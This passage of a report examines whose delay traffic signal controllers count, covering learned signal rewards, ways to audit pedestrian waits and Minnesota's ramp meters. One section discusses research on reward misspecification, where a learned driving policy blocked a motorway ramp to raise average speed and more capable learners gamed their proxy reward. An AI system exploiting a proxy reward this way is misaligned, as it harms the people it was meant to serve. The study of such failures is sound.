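Neither group lost time on average compared with fixed signals, even at traffic levels outside the range used in training. But the fixed timings were easy to beat. Each direction at the junction had 90 seconds of green, making the cycle more than three minutes long. Poudel and colleagues copied these timings from the real signal, but Webster's formula would give a cycle of under 30 seconds for so little traffic. Even with enough time for pedestrians to cross, the cycle could have been far shorter, so an engineer could have achieved some of the same savings by recalculating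 the fixed timings.

The real crossings have no signals, and drivers must give way to people on them. At normal demand, the learned controller saves neither group any time compared with this arrangement, but it is safer because signals separate people from cars. It also saves drivers a worthwhile amount of time only when demand is higher.

The comparison may also have been uneven. At the seven crossings, the fixed plan gave people 16 seconds to cross, with a 7-second walk signal and 9 seconds of clearance. The learned controller could change the signals every 10 seconds, with a 4-second yellow between changes, and the paper describes no equivalent minimum for pedestrians. If the controller sometimes gave them less than 16 seconds, part of its improvement came from a looser constraint.

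Its reward multiplies the number waiting by the longest wait, divides by a scaling constant, and takes the exponential, which penalises long queues and long waits far more than short ones. The researchers chose the scaling constants by experiment, and these constants affect how much weight pedestrians and vehicles get. When the longest wait is 6 seconds, five people at a crossing incur a penalty of about 20, while five cars on a two-way road incur about 6.5. At the junction, the constants slightly favour vehicles instead.

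The researchers also capped the total penalty at 100,000 to keep the calculations stable. Twelve people at a single crossing, one of whom has waited 10 seconds, are enough to reach the cap, and further waiting then adds nothing to the penalty. Average results were still good, but the cap weakens the protection against very long waits that the exponential was meant to provide.

### Counting every delayed person

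The equity study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the person-delay rule from the previous section. Their controller ran three simulated junctions on Elgin Street in Melbourne, and every second its reward was

r = −(people in vehicles moving at under 5 km/h + people waiting to cross)

Both terms count people, so equal weights give a second of each person's time the same value. The controller needs the number of people in each car, which a simulator can supply but a street camera can only estimate.

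The researchers compared it with nine other controllers, running each traffic scenario 20 times. The table shows the results for two of the nine, an earlier learning method called CMRM and a fixed-time plan called the green wave.

| | Elgin Street controller | CMRM | Green wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak: total person delay | 241 hours | 348 hours | 306 hours |
| Off-peak: average vehicle delay | 98 s | 156 s | 140 s |
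| Off-peak: average pedestrian wait | 77 s | 46 s | 316 s |
| Rush hour: total person delay | 770 hours | 1,089 hours | 1,144 hours |
| Rush hour: average vehicle delay | 134 s | 238 s | 258 s |
| Rush hour: average pedestrian wait | 72 s | 57 s | 309 s |

The Elgin Street controller had the lowest total person delay in all seven scenarios, but in each of the six with pedestrians, at least one other controller gave pedestrians shorter waits. The researchers attribute this to the much larger number of people in vehicles. The "equity" in the paper's title means counting people equally, not giving them equal waits, so the longer pedestrian waits aren't a malfunction.

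The green wave's pedestrian waits are hard to believe. A fixed plan with a walk signal in every cycle would need a cycle of more than ten minutes to produce an average wait of 316 seconds, or more than five minutes if each person crossed twice. Either the fixed plans were badly flawed or pedestrians in the simulation could not use the walk signal, so the comparisons with other learning controllers are more informative.

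Two controllers with the same reward and almost the same score can also produce very different waits for pedestrians. When the researchers changed the learning rate, which sets how quickly the controller revises its estimates, the average off-peak pedestrian wait fell from 77 seconds to 49. Vehicle delay rose by only 2 seconds, and total person delay fell by 2%. Chance in training may account for part of the gap, but a city that bought either controller would still get the pedestrian waits that controller produces.

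### A human-centred reward without pedestrians

In the other Melbourne corridor study, which simulates six junctions and a tram line, Zhang and colleagues also call their reward human-centred. It counts only people in cars, buses and trams, although their introduction includes pedestrians and cyclists among the road users to consider. Phases can be as short as 8 seconds, which is too short for most people to cross anything but a narrow road.

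These are the averages over the study's five traffic scenarios:

| | New controller | CMRM | Fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in stationary vehicles at any moment | 766 | 814 | 1,433 |
| Average wait per tram | 99 s | 149 s | 126 s |
| Average wait per bus | 363 s | 257 s | 346 s |

Tram passengers gained, but buses waited 41% longer than under CMRM and slightly longer than under the fixed plan, even though the reward gave each bus passenger the same weight as everyone else.

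The assumed number of people in each car may have contributed. The simulation randomly put one to five people in each car, three on average, so a bus with an average load counted as much as 11 cars. With the 1.3 people per car that Vallyon and Turner assumed in New Zealand, it would count as much as 25. Zhang and colleagues also used a single random seed, a number that fixes the simulation's chance events. Their tests of statistical significance therefore compare moments within one simulated period and don't show whether the differences would hold on another day.

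### Safety first and waiting time last

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)*, avoided reinforcement learning in their controller for a Melbourne junction because a single reward can conceal a trade-off between safety and delay. Before each cycle, the controller predicts the effects of more than 260,000 possible timings. It keeps those with a low risk of dangerous encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, then those with a low risk of such encounters between vehicles, and picks the one with the least delay. The objectives are ranked in a fixed order, with some tolerance at each step.

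The researchers simulated a rush hour 20 times and compared their controller with conventional vehicle-actuated control and with a learning controller rewarded only for cutting delay. They put a dollar cost on danger, based on how close each near miss came to a collision and how badly it could have injured someone.

| Change from vehicle-actuated control | Safety-first controller | Learner rewarded for delay |
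|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian safety cost | −46% | +21% |
| Vehicle safety cost | −48% | +700% |
| Pedestrian delay | +26% | −11% |
| Vehicle delay | +10% | −8% |

The learner did what it was rewarded for, and near misses rose by an estimated 700%. That figure is very uncertain, since its margin of error is larger than the estimate. The intervals for pedestrian safety also overlap heavily, so the evidence for a trade-off between safety and delay is suggestive at best.

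The safety-first controller added the most delay for pedestrians, whose safety came first in the ranking. Dividing the totals by the number of people in the simulation gives an average pedestrian delay of about 68 seconds, up from 54, while average vehicle delay rose from 29 seconds to 32. If longer waits led more people to cross on red, as they did in the Miami experiment, some of the safety gain would disappear.

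Chan and colleagues are right that a city can inspect a ranking more easily than a set of weights inside a reward, but the ranking is reliable only if the predictions behind it are accurate. Their model scored 0.58 for pedestrian risk and 0.59 for vehicle risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They argue that this is enough to exclude clearly unsafe timings, which seems optimistic given how close the scores are to guessing.

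### The car that stopped on the ramp

Rewards can also fail in ways their designers don't foresee. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a ramp. A learned policy drove some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The researchers wanted shorter commutes but rewarded the policy for a proxy, average traffic speed.

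Faster traffic normally means shorter journeys, but cars already on the motorway slow down when others merge. The policy learned to stop a car on the ramp, which trapped the cars behind it and kept traffic on the motorway moving fast.

Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and 5 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge and everyone slows to 70 km/h, the average speed is 70 km/h. If the ramp cars stay stopped and the motorway cars continue at 100 km/h, the average is 80 km/h, so the reward is higher even though five drivers never leave the ramp.

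Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in a reward. Their policy controlled cars, not signals, but each kind has a counterpart at a junction:

| Error | Example from driving | Example from signal control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for hard acceleration | Equal weights in Manchester's delay reward |
| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commute time | People in stationary vehicles in place of delay |
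| Wrong scope | Speeds on motorways but not on local roads | People in vehicles but not on foot |

On the tram corridor, the concept of delay was wrong, because a vehicle counted as delayed only if it was moving at less than 0.02 km/h. A bus crawling through a queue at walking pace would count as having no delay. The researchers acknowledge that this measure is a proxy, and nothing in their results shows that the controller exploited it. On Elgin Street, where the threshold was 5 km/h, the same bus would usually have counted as delayed.

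Wrong scope is the easiest error to find, because anyone who reads the reward can see that it leaves out pedestrians. Wrong weights are harder to spot. In Manchester, a reader would have seen two equal numbers but needed to know how the sensors worked to understand what they meant.

Average speed failed as a reward on the motorway but did best in Manchester, probably because Manchester's side roads were busy. If the controller had ignored them, long queues of stopped cars would have lowered the average. At a junction with only 18 cars an hour on the side road, keeping the main road's light green almost indefinitely could well give a higher average speed than stopping main-road traffic to let them out. A reward that works at one junction may therefore be unsafe at another, so a city would need to test it at junctions where one road is much quieter than the other.

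### More capable controllers

Pan and colleagues also varied how capable their learners were, such as by changing the size of the neural network and the length of training. More capable learners often earned a higher proxy reward while doing worse by the true objective. Sometimes the change was abrupt. In the merge, policies with smaller networks let the cars join the motorway, while those with larger networks blocked the ramp. A controller that showed no problem in a city's tests could therefore develop one after an upgrade, even if the reward stayed the same.

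The Melbourne studies contain something similar, though in a milder form. Zhang and colleagues tested their Elgin Street controller with and without its main technical improvement, a way of splitting each decision into simpler parts:

| Scenario | Change in total person delay with the improvement | Average pedestrian wait without it | Average pedestrian wait with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | −16% | 51 s | 77 s |
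| Rush hour | −30% | 55 s | 72 s |
| Morning school traffic | −47% | 60 s | 78 s |

The better optimiser made pedestrians wait longer in all three scenarios. On the tram corridor, adding the last component of the new method cut the number of people in stationary vehicles by 17% but lengthened the average bus wait by 49%.

Whether these are failures depends on the city's aims. If the city wants the lowest total person delay, the improved Elgin Street controller is better despite the longer pedestrian waits. If it also wants pedestrians to wait less than a minute on average, the reward omits a goal that the weaker controller happened to meet.

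### Staying close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) follows up this work by explaining why sensible proxies fail. It starts from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it rises and falls with the true objective in the situations that the reference policy produces. Optimising the reward can then lead to situations where the two no longer move together. Ordinary drivers rarely park on a ramp to keep the motorway clear, so data on ordinary driving would show higher average speeds going with shorter commutes.

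Their remedy is to penalise a learner for moving too far from the reference policy. They found that comparing the situations the two policies lead to works better than comparing individual actions. This makes sense for signals, because extending a green by another 0.6 seconds is normal, but a controller that keeps doing so for half an hour produces a situation that no ordinary signal would.

For an existing junction, the obvious reference is the current timing plan. Staying near it should prevent extreme results like the 850-second waits in Manchester, but would also tend to preserve the plan's priorities. A controller that stayed close to Mercer Street's original settings would have kept the 7-second walk signals. A firm maximum wait is simpler and doesn't depend on the old plan being fair. In the Manchester simulation, a rule that started the pedestrian phase within a minute of a button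 press would have prevented the 850-second waits under any of the 30 rewards.

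## How can outsiders find out whose delay a system counts?

Outsiders can estimate how long a signal system makes pedestrians wait if they can get its timing records. They can also read its objective and settings, time waits on the street, or run the controller in a simulator. Each method reveals something the others don't. Western Australia publishes signal timing data, but New South Wales, where SCATS was developed, refused to do so in 2025.

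### Reading the objective and settings

Reading a controller's objective is the quickest check. It shows which groups the designers left out but, as in Manchester, it doesn't always show how much an included group counts. Much of a pedestrian's wait also comes from settings outside the objective, such as the maximum cycle time.

Public descriptions are a weaker guide. WalkSydney's *Why won’t Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?* quotes the SCATS website's description of a platform that optimises "the movement of people and goods", but the system's saturation figures cover only vehicles.

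Transport for NSW's standards also differ in how they treat pedestrian delay. When designers have to compromise, its signal design standard of March 2026 ranks delay to people walking and cycling second, after safety and ahead of capacity. Its 2024 operations standard, still in force in April 2026, describes the clearance time after a walk signal as potentially "wasted time" that vehicles could have used. Someone who read only the design standard would expect short waits for pedestrians. To find out which approach a particular junction follows, they would need its settings or a record of how it ran.

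### New South Wales and Western Australia

In April 2025, WalkSydney and Better Streets asked Transport for NSW to publish SCATS phase timings for the whole network, or a plan for doing so. The agency replied in May that it did not publish the data and had no plans to. In June it said this was "a matter of policy" and offered a meeting, which took place in July. The campaigners then reduced their request to one weekday of data for all the state's signals. The agency refused in August, in the same words as in May.

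WalkSydney argues that signal timings should be as public as a bus or train timetable, so that communities and researchers can see the trade-offs between road users. SCATS sets its timings as traffic arrives, so it has no timetable to publish in advance. A record of how the signals ran would be closer to a railway's punctuality record, and the case for publishing it is just as good.

The replies that WalkSydney quotes give no reason beyond policy. Transport for NSW releases signal data through an online portal, but only for insurance cases and traffic modelling, and under a licence it can revoke. This suggests it sees the records as material for professionals. It could reasonably worry that the public would misread them, since the number of button presses is a very poor measure of the number of pedestrians. Answering requests also takes staff time.

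Western Australia's practice weakens both arguments, because its road agency also runs SCATS. Main Roads WA's *TrafficMap Information Sheet Traffic Lights* (2020) describes an online map with vehicle counts and signal data, which the agency updates every three months with data from one full week without public or school holidays. Publishing four ordinary weeks a year keeps the work manageable and is enough to reveal long cycles or short walk signals. It can't show how the signals behaved during a festival or on the day of a complaint, so people have to request records for particular dates separately.

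Open access can also lapse. Western Australia had a real-time feed of SCATS data too, but the feed's entry on the national data portal, Main Roads WA's *Real-Time Traffic Data at Signalised Intersections* (2025), lists the service as out of order with no return date.

Outsiders can learn little about pedestrians' delay from vehicle data alone. Victoria publishes SCATS vehicle counts for each detector and lane at 15-minute intervals in DataVic's *Traffic Signal Volume Data 2021* (2025). An outsider can use these counts to work out how many vehicles used a junction, but not how often the walk signal came on.

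New South Wales does not seem to have changed its policy in 2026, but at least one academic researcher has obtained SCATS logs from some Sydney junctions and used them to estimate pedestrian numbers and delay.

### What phase timings reveal

A log of when each walk signal started and ended is enough to calculate the average wait for people who arrive at random and obey the signal. Nobody has to count them. If C is the length of each cycle and R is the part of it without a walk signal, then

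average wait = ΣR² / 2ΣC

This is the earlier pedestrian-wait formula, extended to cycles of different lengths. Squaring R gives long gaps extra weight, because more people arrive during them and each waits longer on average. With a 7-second walk signal in every 120-second cycle, the average wait is 53 seconds. If the signal skips every second walk phase, R becomes 233 seconds out of 240 and the average wait rises to 113 seconds. A few days of such logs could have shown how often Mercer Street's signals skipped the walk phase.

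At a crossing with a push button, though, a missing walk signal may only mean that nobody wanted to cross. To tell whether the system ignored someone, an outsider needs the record of button presses as well as the phase record. SCATS keeps button presses in its event history.

### Estimating pedestrian delay from button presses

Modern controllers can keep high-resolution logs, which record the time of each signal change and each accepted button press. These logs seldom include a count of pedestrians, since SCATS ignores repeat presses.

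The time before the first press, which SCOOT's pedestrian feature used, is a better clue. Suppose people who would press the button arrive at random during a 90-second wait between walk signals. If three arrive on average, somebody presses in 95% of cycles. If six arrive on average, somebody presses in nearly 100%, so the number of logged presses hardly changes. But the first press comes after about 15 seconds on average instead of 30.

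Levinson (2026), in *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency*, turned this idea into a method and tested it in Sydney. It starts by estimating how often someone arrives who would press the button:

arrival rate = number of cycles with a press / (total time before first presses + total waiting time in cycles without a press)

The calculation should include signal cycles in which nobody presses the button, because they are evidence that few people came. Leaving them out would make a quiet crossing look busy.

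For example, a crossing might have 36 cycles of 100 seconds in an hour, each with a 10-second walk signal. In 30 of them, the first press comes 40 seconds after the walk signal ends. In the other six, nobody presses during the 90 seconds between walk signals. The rate is 30 / (1,200 + 540), or one arrival every 58 seconds, which is about 62 arrivals in the hour.

The first person in each of the 30 cycles then waits R seconds for the walk signal, here 50. Others arrive during that time at the estimated rate and wait half of it on average, so the total for one cycle is

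delay = R + (arrival rate × R²) / 2

This comes to about 72 seconds per cycle, or 2,150 seconds over the hour.

Both results are too low, because some people arrive in groups and many never press the button. Levinson compared the estimates with observations of 1,744 pedestrians at 14 crossings and found that both had to be multiplied by about 2.2 on average. In the example, this gives 137 people who wait 34 seconds each.

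The average correction from the first set also predicted the total for a second set of 2,003 pedestrians, filmed at three other junctions, to within about 3%. Individual crossings varied much more. When Levinson predicted each crossing from the others in its set, the predicted number of pedestrians was wrong by 22 to 24% on average. The correction needed for delay ranged from 1.2 to 3.8 across the filmed crossings, so applying the average of 2.2 would nearly double the true delay at one crossing and miss 40% of it at another. The method is much better suited to estimating totals for a district than to arguing about a single crossing.

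The close match between the two sets is also partly luck, because in the filmed set people who did not press accounted for more of the correction and other errors for less. Levinson's supplementary tables also include a simpler method, which multiplies the number of observed presses by a constant. Its average error at the first 14 crossings was 24.3%, almost the same as the 23.9% for the method based on timing.

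Because agencies often have no figures for pedestrian delay, Karimpour, Anderson and colleagues developed a statistical method to estimate it directly in *Estimating Pedestrian Delay at Signalized Intersections Using High-Resolution Event-Based Data* (2021). According to Levinson, its estimates for four junctions in Arizona were off by 10 seconds on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 30-second wait from a 60-second one, but not to detect many of the improvements described in earlier sections.

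Some agencies can already do this themselves. In Victoria, the Department of Transport and Planning's *Pedestrian Analytics* (2026) presents a tool that calculates pedestrian delay from SCATS logs. One of its charts shows how a sticking push button distorted the results, so it is worth looking at individual cycles before trusting an average. The slides are labelled confidential but are on a public website.

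### People who leave no trace

Levinson's first set of observations shows how little of a crowd a controller would record:

| At 14 Sydney crossings | Pressed the button | Did not press |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed legally | 478 | 1,187 |
| Crossed illegally | 20 | 43 |

Most people who didn't press had no need to, because someone else already had or the walk signal was showing. Observers saw 513 presses, but only 422 were the first in their cycle. A SCATS log of those hours would therefore have shown about one request for every four people.

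Transport for NSW's design standard recommends automatic walk signals where somebody presses the button in more than 85% of cycles for part of the day. At Levinson's crossings, somebody pressed in 86% of cycles when an average of 3.5 people arrived per cycle, so a crossing may need a steady flow of pedestrians to qualify. Once the signal is automatic, people have less reason to press the button, and the log gives much less evidence of how many pedestrians there are.

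People who cross on red distort the record. If they don't press the button, the controller doesn't register them. If they press it but cross before the walk signal, the controller logs a request and later shows the signal to an empty kerb. The method based on first presses would count them as waiting until that signal appeared.

At the filmed junctions, 666 people, a third of the total, started crossing before the walk signal, saving an average of 27 seconds each. If everyone had waited, the average delay across all pedestrians would have been 23 seconds instead of the recorded 15. A city that measured only actual waits could therefore conclude that a crossing had improved when more people had lost patience and crossed early. It is better to report both averages, along with the share of people who cross on red.

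### Timing waits on the street

Anyone with a stopwatch can time a signal without permission. Jake Coppinger's website Better Intersections asks people to record how long each crossing stays green, flashing red and solid red. According to Micromobility Report's *Infrastructure News*, about 200 people contributed almost 400 entries in its first year. New South Wales had about 4,860 sets of signals in late 2025, so those entries could cover at most about 8% of them.

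The magazine reports the site's average wait as around 90 seconds, which looks too high. With a 6-second walk signal, that average would require a cycle of more than three minutes. The figure is more likely the average cycle time, or the wait of somebody who has just missed the signal. Volunteers may also choose crossings that annoy them, and a wait timed at an adaptive signal at 8:30 in the morning is a poor guide to the wait there at 10 at night. Individual entries are still useful, because a single accurately timed three-minute wait can disprove a claim that nobody waits more than two.

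Street surveys are the only way to count pedestrians who cross on red, walk away or never press the button. But watching every signal in New South Wales for one hour each would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. A sensible compromise is to watch a small, varied sample and use it to correct estimates from the logs, as Levinson did, though somebody still has to release the logs.

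### Testing the controller in simulation

In a simulator, a tester can change one thing and keep everything else the same, which isn't possible with records of past traffic. Suppose the tester runs the same hour of traffic twice, and the second time adds 40 people to a crowd that has already pressed the button. If the green times don't change, the controller gives the extra people no weight. The tester can then add cars to a competing approach until the green times shift by a few seconds, and check whether adding any number of pedestrians has the same effect.

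This kind of test matters most for learning controllers, because two controllers with the same reward can give pedestrians very different waits, as on Elgin Street.

Outsiders can rarely test the exact system on the street, because the makers of SCOOT and SCATS keep the details secret. Transport for NSW has a procedure for simulating real SCATS junctions, but it requires data from the agency's network operations team, which also reviews the work twice. A simulation with the wrong settings, or with pedestrians who always obey the signal, could make a controller look better than it is.

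### Inferring an implicit weight

Even without seeing a formula, an outsider can learn something from the changes an agency accepts or refuses. Suppose a shorter cycle would save 2,000 pedestrians 10 seconds each and cost 1,500 vehicle occupants 4 seconds each. The pedestrians would save 20,000 seconds and the occupants would lose 6,000. Let w be the value of a pedestrian's second relative to an occupant's. If delay is all that matters, the agency should refuse the change only if

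20,000w ≤ 6,000, so w ≤ 0.3

The system's refusal means that it weights a second of a pedestrian's delay at no more than 0.3 of a second of a vehicle occupant's, which is below even the 0.38 in New Zealand's "behavioural" values of time.

One refusal sets only an upper limit on the weight the agency gives pedestrians' delay, and an approval sets a lower limit. If the same agency accepts a change elsewhere that saves pedestrians 12,000 seconds and adds 2,400 seconds to occupants' delay, it values a pedestrian's second at 0.2 of an occupant's or more. That narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.3. If it also accepts a change that implies a weight of at least 0.5, no single weight explains all its decisions. It may have had other reasons, or nobody may have compared the cases.

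Outsiders can interpret a city's choice of cycle time in the same way. At the crossroads in the first section, shortening the cycle from 77 seconds to 60 would delay each driver by about 3 more seconds and save each pedestrian about 8. If equal numbers of people drive and walk there, choosing 77 implies that the city gives pedestrians' delay at most 3/8 (about 0.38) of the weight it gives drivers' delay. Outsiders can infer little about how a city values pedestrians' time from a cycle longer than the drivers' optimum, which suggests an oversight or some aim other than reducing delay.

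Several things could break the inference:

- The agency may have expected a different result. If it thought occupants would lose 15 seconds each, it would have put their total loss at 22,500 seconds and could have refused while valuing everyone's time equally.
- The pedestrians' saving may be smaller than it looks. If people who already cross on red account for a third of it, the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.45.
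- Delay may not be the only consideration. A shorter cycle could cause queues to block the next junction, hold up buses that the count left out, or leave too little time for people to cross safely.
- Nobody may have considered the change. The weight then describes how the system treats people, and tells us nothing about what its owners intended.

The last possibility is probably common. The calculation is still worth doing because it turns a vague complaint about priorities into a number that an agency can dispute by publishing its own estimates. For instance, Transport for NSW shortened cycles in central Sydney in 2018 but did not extend the change to nearby neighbourhoods. Traffic and pedestrian counts for both areas would show whether the same weight could justify both decisions.

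### Reward Reports

Outsiders would have to infer less if operators kept a public record of their objectives. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a record for systems that learn or that engineers repeatedly update. The record lists the quantities in the reward ("performance metrics") separately from those the operator only monitors ("oversight metrics"). It also covers known failures, the people affected, how they can contest decisions, and which events should trigger a review. A dated log records each change and the reason for it.

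One of their worked examples is a hypothetical controller at a motorway exit in Oakland, California. It advises connected self-driving cars on speed and lane choice, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward is

r = v* − |v* − v| − α Σ max(h* − h, 0)

Here v is the average speed of traffic and v* is the desired speed, 25 metres per second. The last term, with α set to 0.1, penalises each advised car that follows the one in front by less than h*, which is one second. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two advised cars are each half a second too close, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1, or 19.9, so the low speed reduces it by 5 and the close following by only 0.1.

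The invented log runs for eight months:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | First version, based on simulation alone |
| January 2021 | Trial begins on the road; state and city officials agree to meet about every six weeks |
| February 2021 | Results fall short of the simulation; engineers lengthen the modelled road from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the controller |
| April 2021 | Officials report that the controller holds back diesel vehicles; they start monitoring this but leave the reward alone, as accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased |
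| May 2021 | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit; no further changes |
| June 2021 | Residents of nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles on their streets; officials call an emergency meeting and set up a taskforce |

The reward has no term for diesel vehicles. Gilbert and colleagues don't state the cause, but they note that heavy vehicles accelerate differently than the designers assumed. A controller rewarded mainly for speed could plausibly do better by discouraging heavy vehicles.

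The log becomes useful in June, when officials use it to connect the residents' complaints with a problem recorded in April, but it doesn't make anyone act sooner. The officials wait ten weeks because they are watching for complaints from drivers, while most of the harm falls on people who live beyond the edge of the system. Those residents have no formal way to contest its decisions; only the two city departments do. As of the last entry, the taskforce has not yet reported and nobody has fixed the controller.

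The example also names buses, cyclists and homeless pedestrians as groups that the controller might treat unfairly, but all of its original oversight metrics measure vehicles in general. Listing a group achieves little unless somebody measures what happens to that group. The log isn't entirely reliable either, because one part of the report dates the first record of the diesel problem to February and another to April.

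A signal operator could adapt the format without using machine learning. A report on Mercer Street's SCOOT system might have listed vehicle delay as the objective and the average pedestrian wait as an oversight metric, and called for a review if that wait passed 45 seconds. The 7-second walk signals and the complaints about them would then have appeared in the same document. The main weakness is that operators write these reports themselves, so outsiders would still need timing logs to check them.

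### Registers and the EU AI Act

Some governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government now runs a national one. Residents can use a register to find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it. They can also learn whose delay a traffic signal counts, but only if the register requires enough detail. They would learn almost nothing from an entry that repeated the SCATS website's line about moving people and goods. A useful entry would give the signal's objective, its maximum cycle time, the groups that its sensors can detect, and the latest average wait for each group.

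The EU's AI Act imposes stronger duties, but they mainly concern safety. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, test accuracy, and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

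Many signal controllers may fall outside this category. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. At most junctions, separate equipment prevents conflicting greens and enforces minimum crossing times, so if the software that divides up the green time fails, queues usually get longer. Older systems that only follow rules written by engineers may not count as AI under the Act.

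A city could argue the opposite, since long waits lead more people to cross on red, as they did in the Miami experiment. But that argument depends on the waits being dangerous. A controller that safely keeps pedestrians waiting two minutes to save drivers a few seconds is working as its designers intended, and its treatment of pedestrians would probably not make it high-risk.

The Act exempts even high-risk traffic systems from some of the duties most useful to outsiders. Public bodies that use high-risk AI generally have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. Neither rule applies to critical infrastructure, the category that includes road traffic. Systems in that category also go into national registers instead of the EU's public database. A European city could therefore meet all its duties under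 the Act without publishing how long its signals keep people waiting.

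## Do the same choices arise in other systems that ration shared infrastructure?

Motorway ramp meters, airport landing slots and school timetables also ration something scarce, and each has led to arguments about whose time counts. The best evidence comes from Minnesota, which switched off its ramp meters for nearly eight weeks in 2000 and measured the effects.

### Queues that the objective left out

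A ramp meter is a traffic light on a motorway entrance that lets cars in a few at a time. It breaks up groups of merging cars and keeps the flow just below what the next bottleneck can carry. By 2000, Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) had about 430 meters in Minneapolis and Saint Paul.

Its control method, ZONE, divided each motorway into sections that ended at a bottleneck. Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, give the balance that ZONE tried to maintain in each section:

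metered entries = exits + bottleneck capacity + spare room − traffic from upstream − unmetered entries

Suppose the bottleneck can carry 6,000 vehicles an hour and there is no spare room. Each hour 1,200 vehicles leave the section, 5,000 arrive from upstream and 700 enter without passing a meter. The meters can then admit 1,500 an hour. If 2,100 drivers an hour want to enter, 600 are waiting after an hour. The last of them will wait 24 minutes, which the equation does not take into account.

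Some real waits at the ramp meters passed 20 minutes, according to *Metering Motoring* (streets.mn, 2014), a history by David Levinson, who studied the meters while at the University of Minnesota. He writes that the engineers did not see ramp delay as an important measure and were sure that total delay had fallen if the motorway carried more cars at higher speeds. In 1999 the chief ramp meter engineer told a newspaper that drivers with no faster route were people to "encourage to change jobs or change houses".

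Dick Day, a state senator from a rural town outside the metered area, campaigned to turn the meters off. MnDOT responded by commissioning three university studies, none of which involved a shutdown, but the legislature still ordered one.

### What the shutdown measured

Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared five weeks with the meters on and five with them off, focusing on four motorway corridors. It left out the first week after the switch because drivers were still adjusting.

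| Measure | Change with meters off |
|---|---|
| Average wait at a metered ramp | −2.3 minutes |
| Travel time over about nine miles of motorway | +2.5 minutes (22%) |
| Unpredictability of motorway travel time | +91% |
| Motorway traffic volume | −9% |
| Peak-period crashes, adjusted for the season | +26% |

When the meters were turned off, a driver who passed a meter and then drove nine miles lost only about 12 seconds on average. The consultants valued the meters' benefits at $40 million a year, of which savings in ordinary travel time made up just $247,000. Fewer unexpected delays contributed $25 million and fewer crashes $18 million. The engineers were therefore right that the meters were worth having, though on a normal day they mainly moved delay from some drivers to others.

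Levinson and Zhang (2004), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, found that metering on Highway 169 helped people travelling more than three exits and hurt everyone else. In the four corridors, 46% of peak travellers did not routinely face a working meter, often because they had joined the motorway further out, so they got the faster road without the wait. Day's constituents were probably among them whenever they drove into the cities.

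The shutdown was an imperfect experiment. The weeks without meters came later in the autumn than the weeks with them, and the 82% rise in crashes is the figure before the consultants adjusted for darker evenings and worse weather. Nobody established where all the missing traffic went, so some of the effects on local streets are unknown. But it was a much better test than most signal evaluations, because it covered the whole network and measured the waits of drivers who had been held at the ramps.

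Most people surveyed while the meters were shut down thought traffic had got worse, yet support for restoring the old settings fell from about 20% to 10%, while support for modifying the system rose from 60% to 70%. Drivers had learned that the meters were useful but still thought the waits were too long.

### The price of a four-minute limit

MnDOT first brought the meters back with shorter hours and faster release rates. Motorway travel times were 5 to 10% longer in 2001 than in 2000, and support for a complete shutdown dropped from 21% to about 14% over the same period, according to US DOT's *In Minneapolis-St.Paul, an evaluation of the effectiveness of ramp meters* (2002).

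In 2002 the department introduced a new method that kept the objective of moving as much traffic as possible on the motorway but limited how long drivers could wait on the ramps. MnDOT's *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study* gives the limits as four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between motorways. A 2009 MnDOT technical summary describes the four-minute maximum as a requirement of state law. The maximum wait is also a setting in IRIS, the software that runs the meters.

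Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated the old and new methods on two motorways, using traffic from three afternoons on each:

| Change from the old method to the new one | Highway 169 | I-94 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay on ramps | −73% to −81% | −63% to −64% |
| Delay on the motorway | +342% to +532% | +138% to +202% |
| Total delay | +36% to +133% | +31% to +70% |

On four of the six afternoons, total delay was even higher than with no meters. The new method still reduced stops on the motorway, which may have prevented some crashes.

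These figures probably overstate how much the limit added to total delay. Together, the simulated comparisons imply that the old method cut total delay by 15 to 54% compared with no metering, but the real shutdown showed almost no saving in ordinary travel time. The new method also released cars from many ramps sooner than the limit required. On one simulated afternoon, the longest wait was under two minutes at 13 of 17 ramps on Highway 169, while three other ramps broke the four-minute limit. A better-designed method could have held cars longer at those 13 ramps, and by 2009 MnDOT was reporting that a revised version performed significantly better overall.

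### Sharing delay between ramps in Amsterdam

A limit protects the driver who waits longest but does nothing to even out shorter waits. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026), in *C-EQ-ALINEA*, try to spread delay more evenly by making neighbouring ramps share information. They start from ALINEA, a widely used method in which each ramp works alone:

new entry rate = old entry rate + K × (target occupancy − measured occupancy)

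Occupancy is the share of time that vehicles cover a detector on the motorway, and K sets how strongly the meter reacts. C-EQ-ALINEA adds a term that moves each ramp's entry rate towards a weighted average of its neighbours' rates, with nearer ramps counting more. If a ramp admits 300 cars an hour, its neighbours average 500 and the term has a strength of 0.1, the term raises the ramp's rate by 20 cars an hour.

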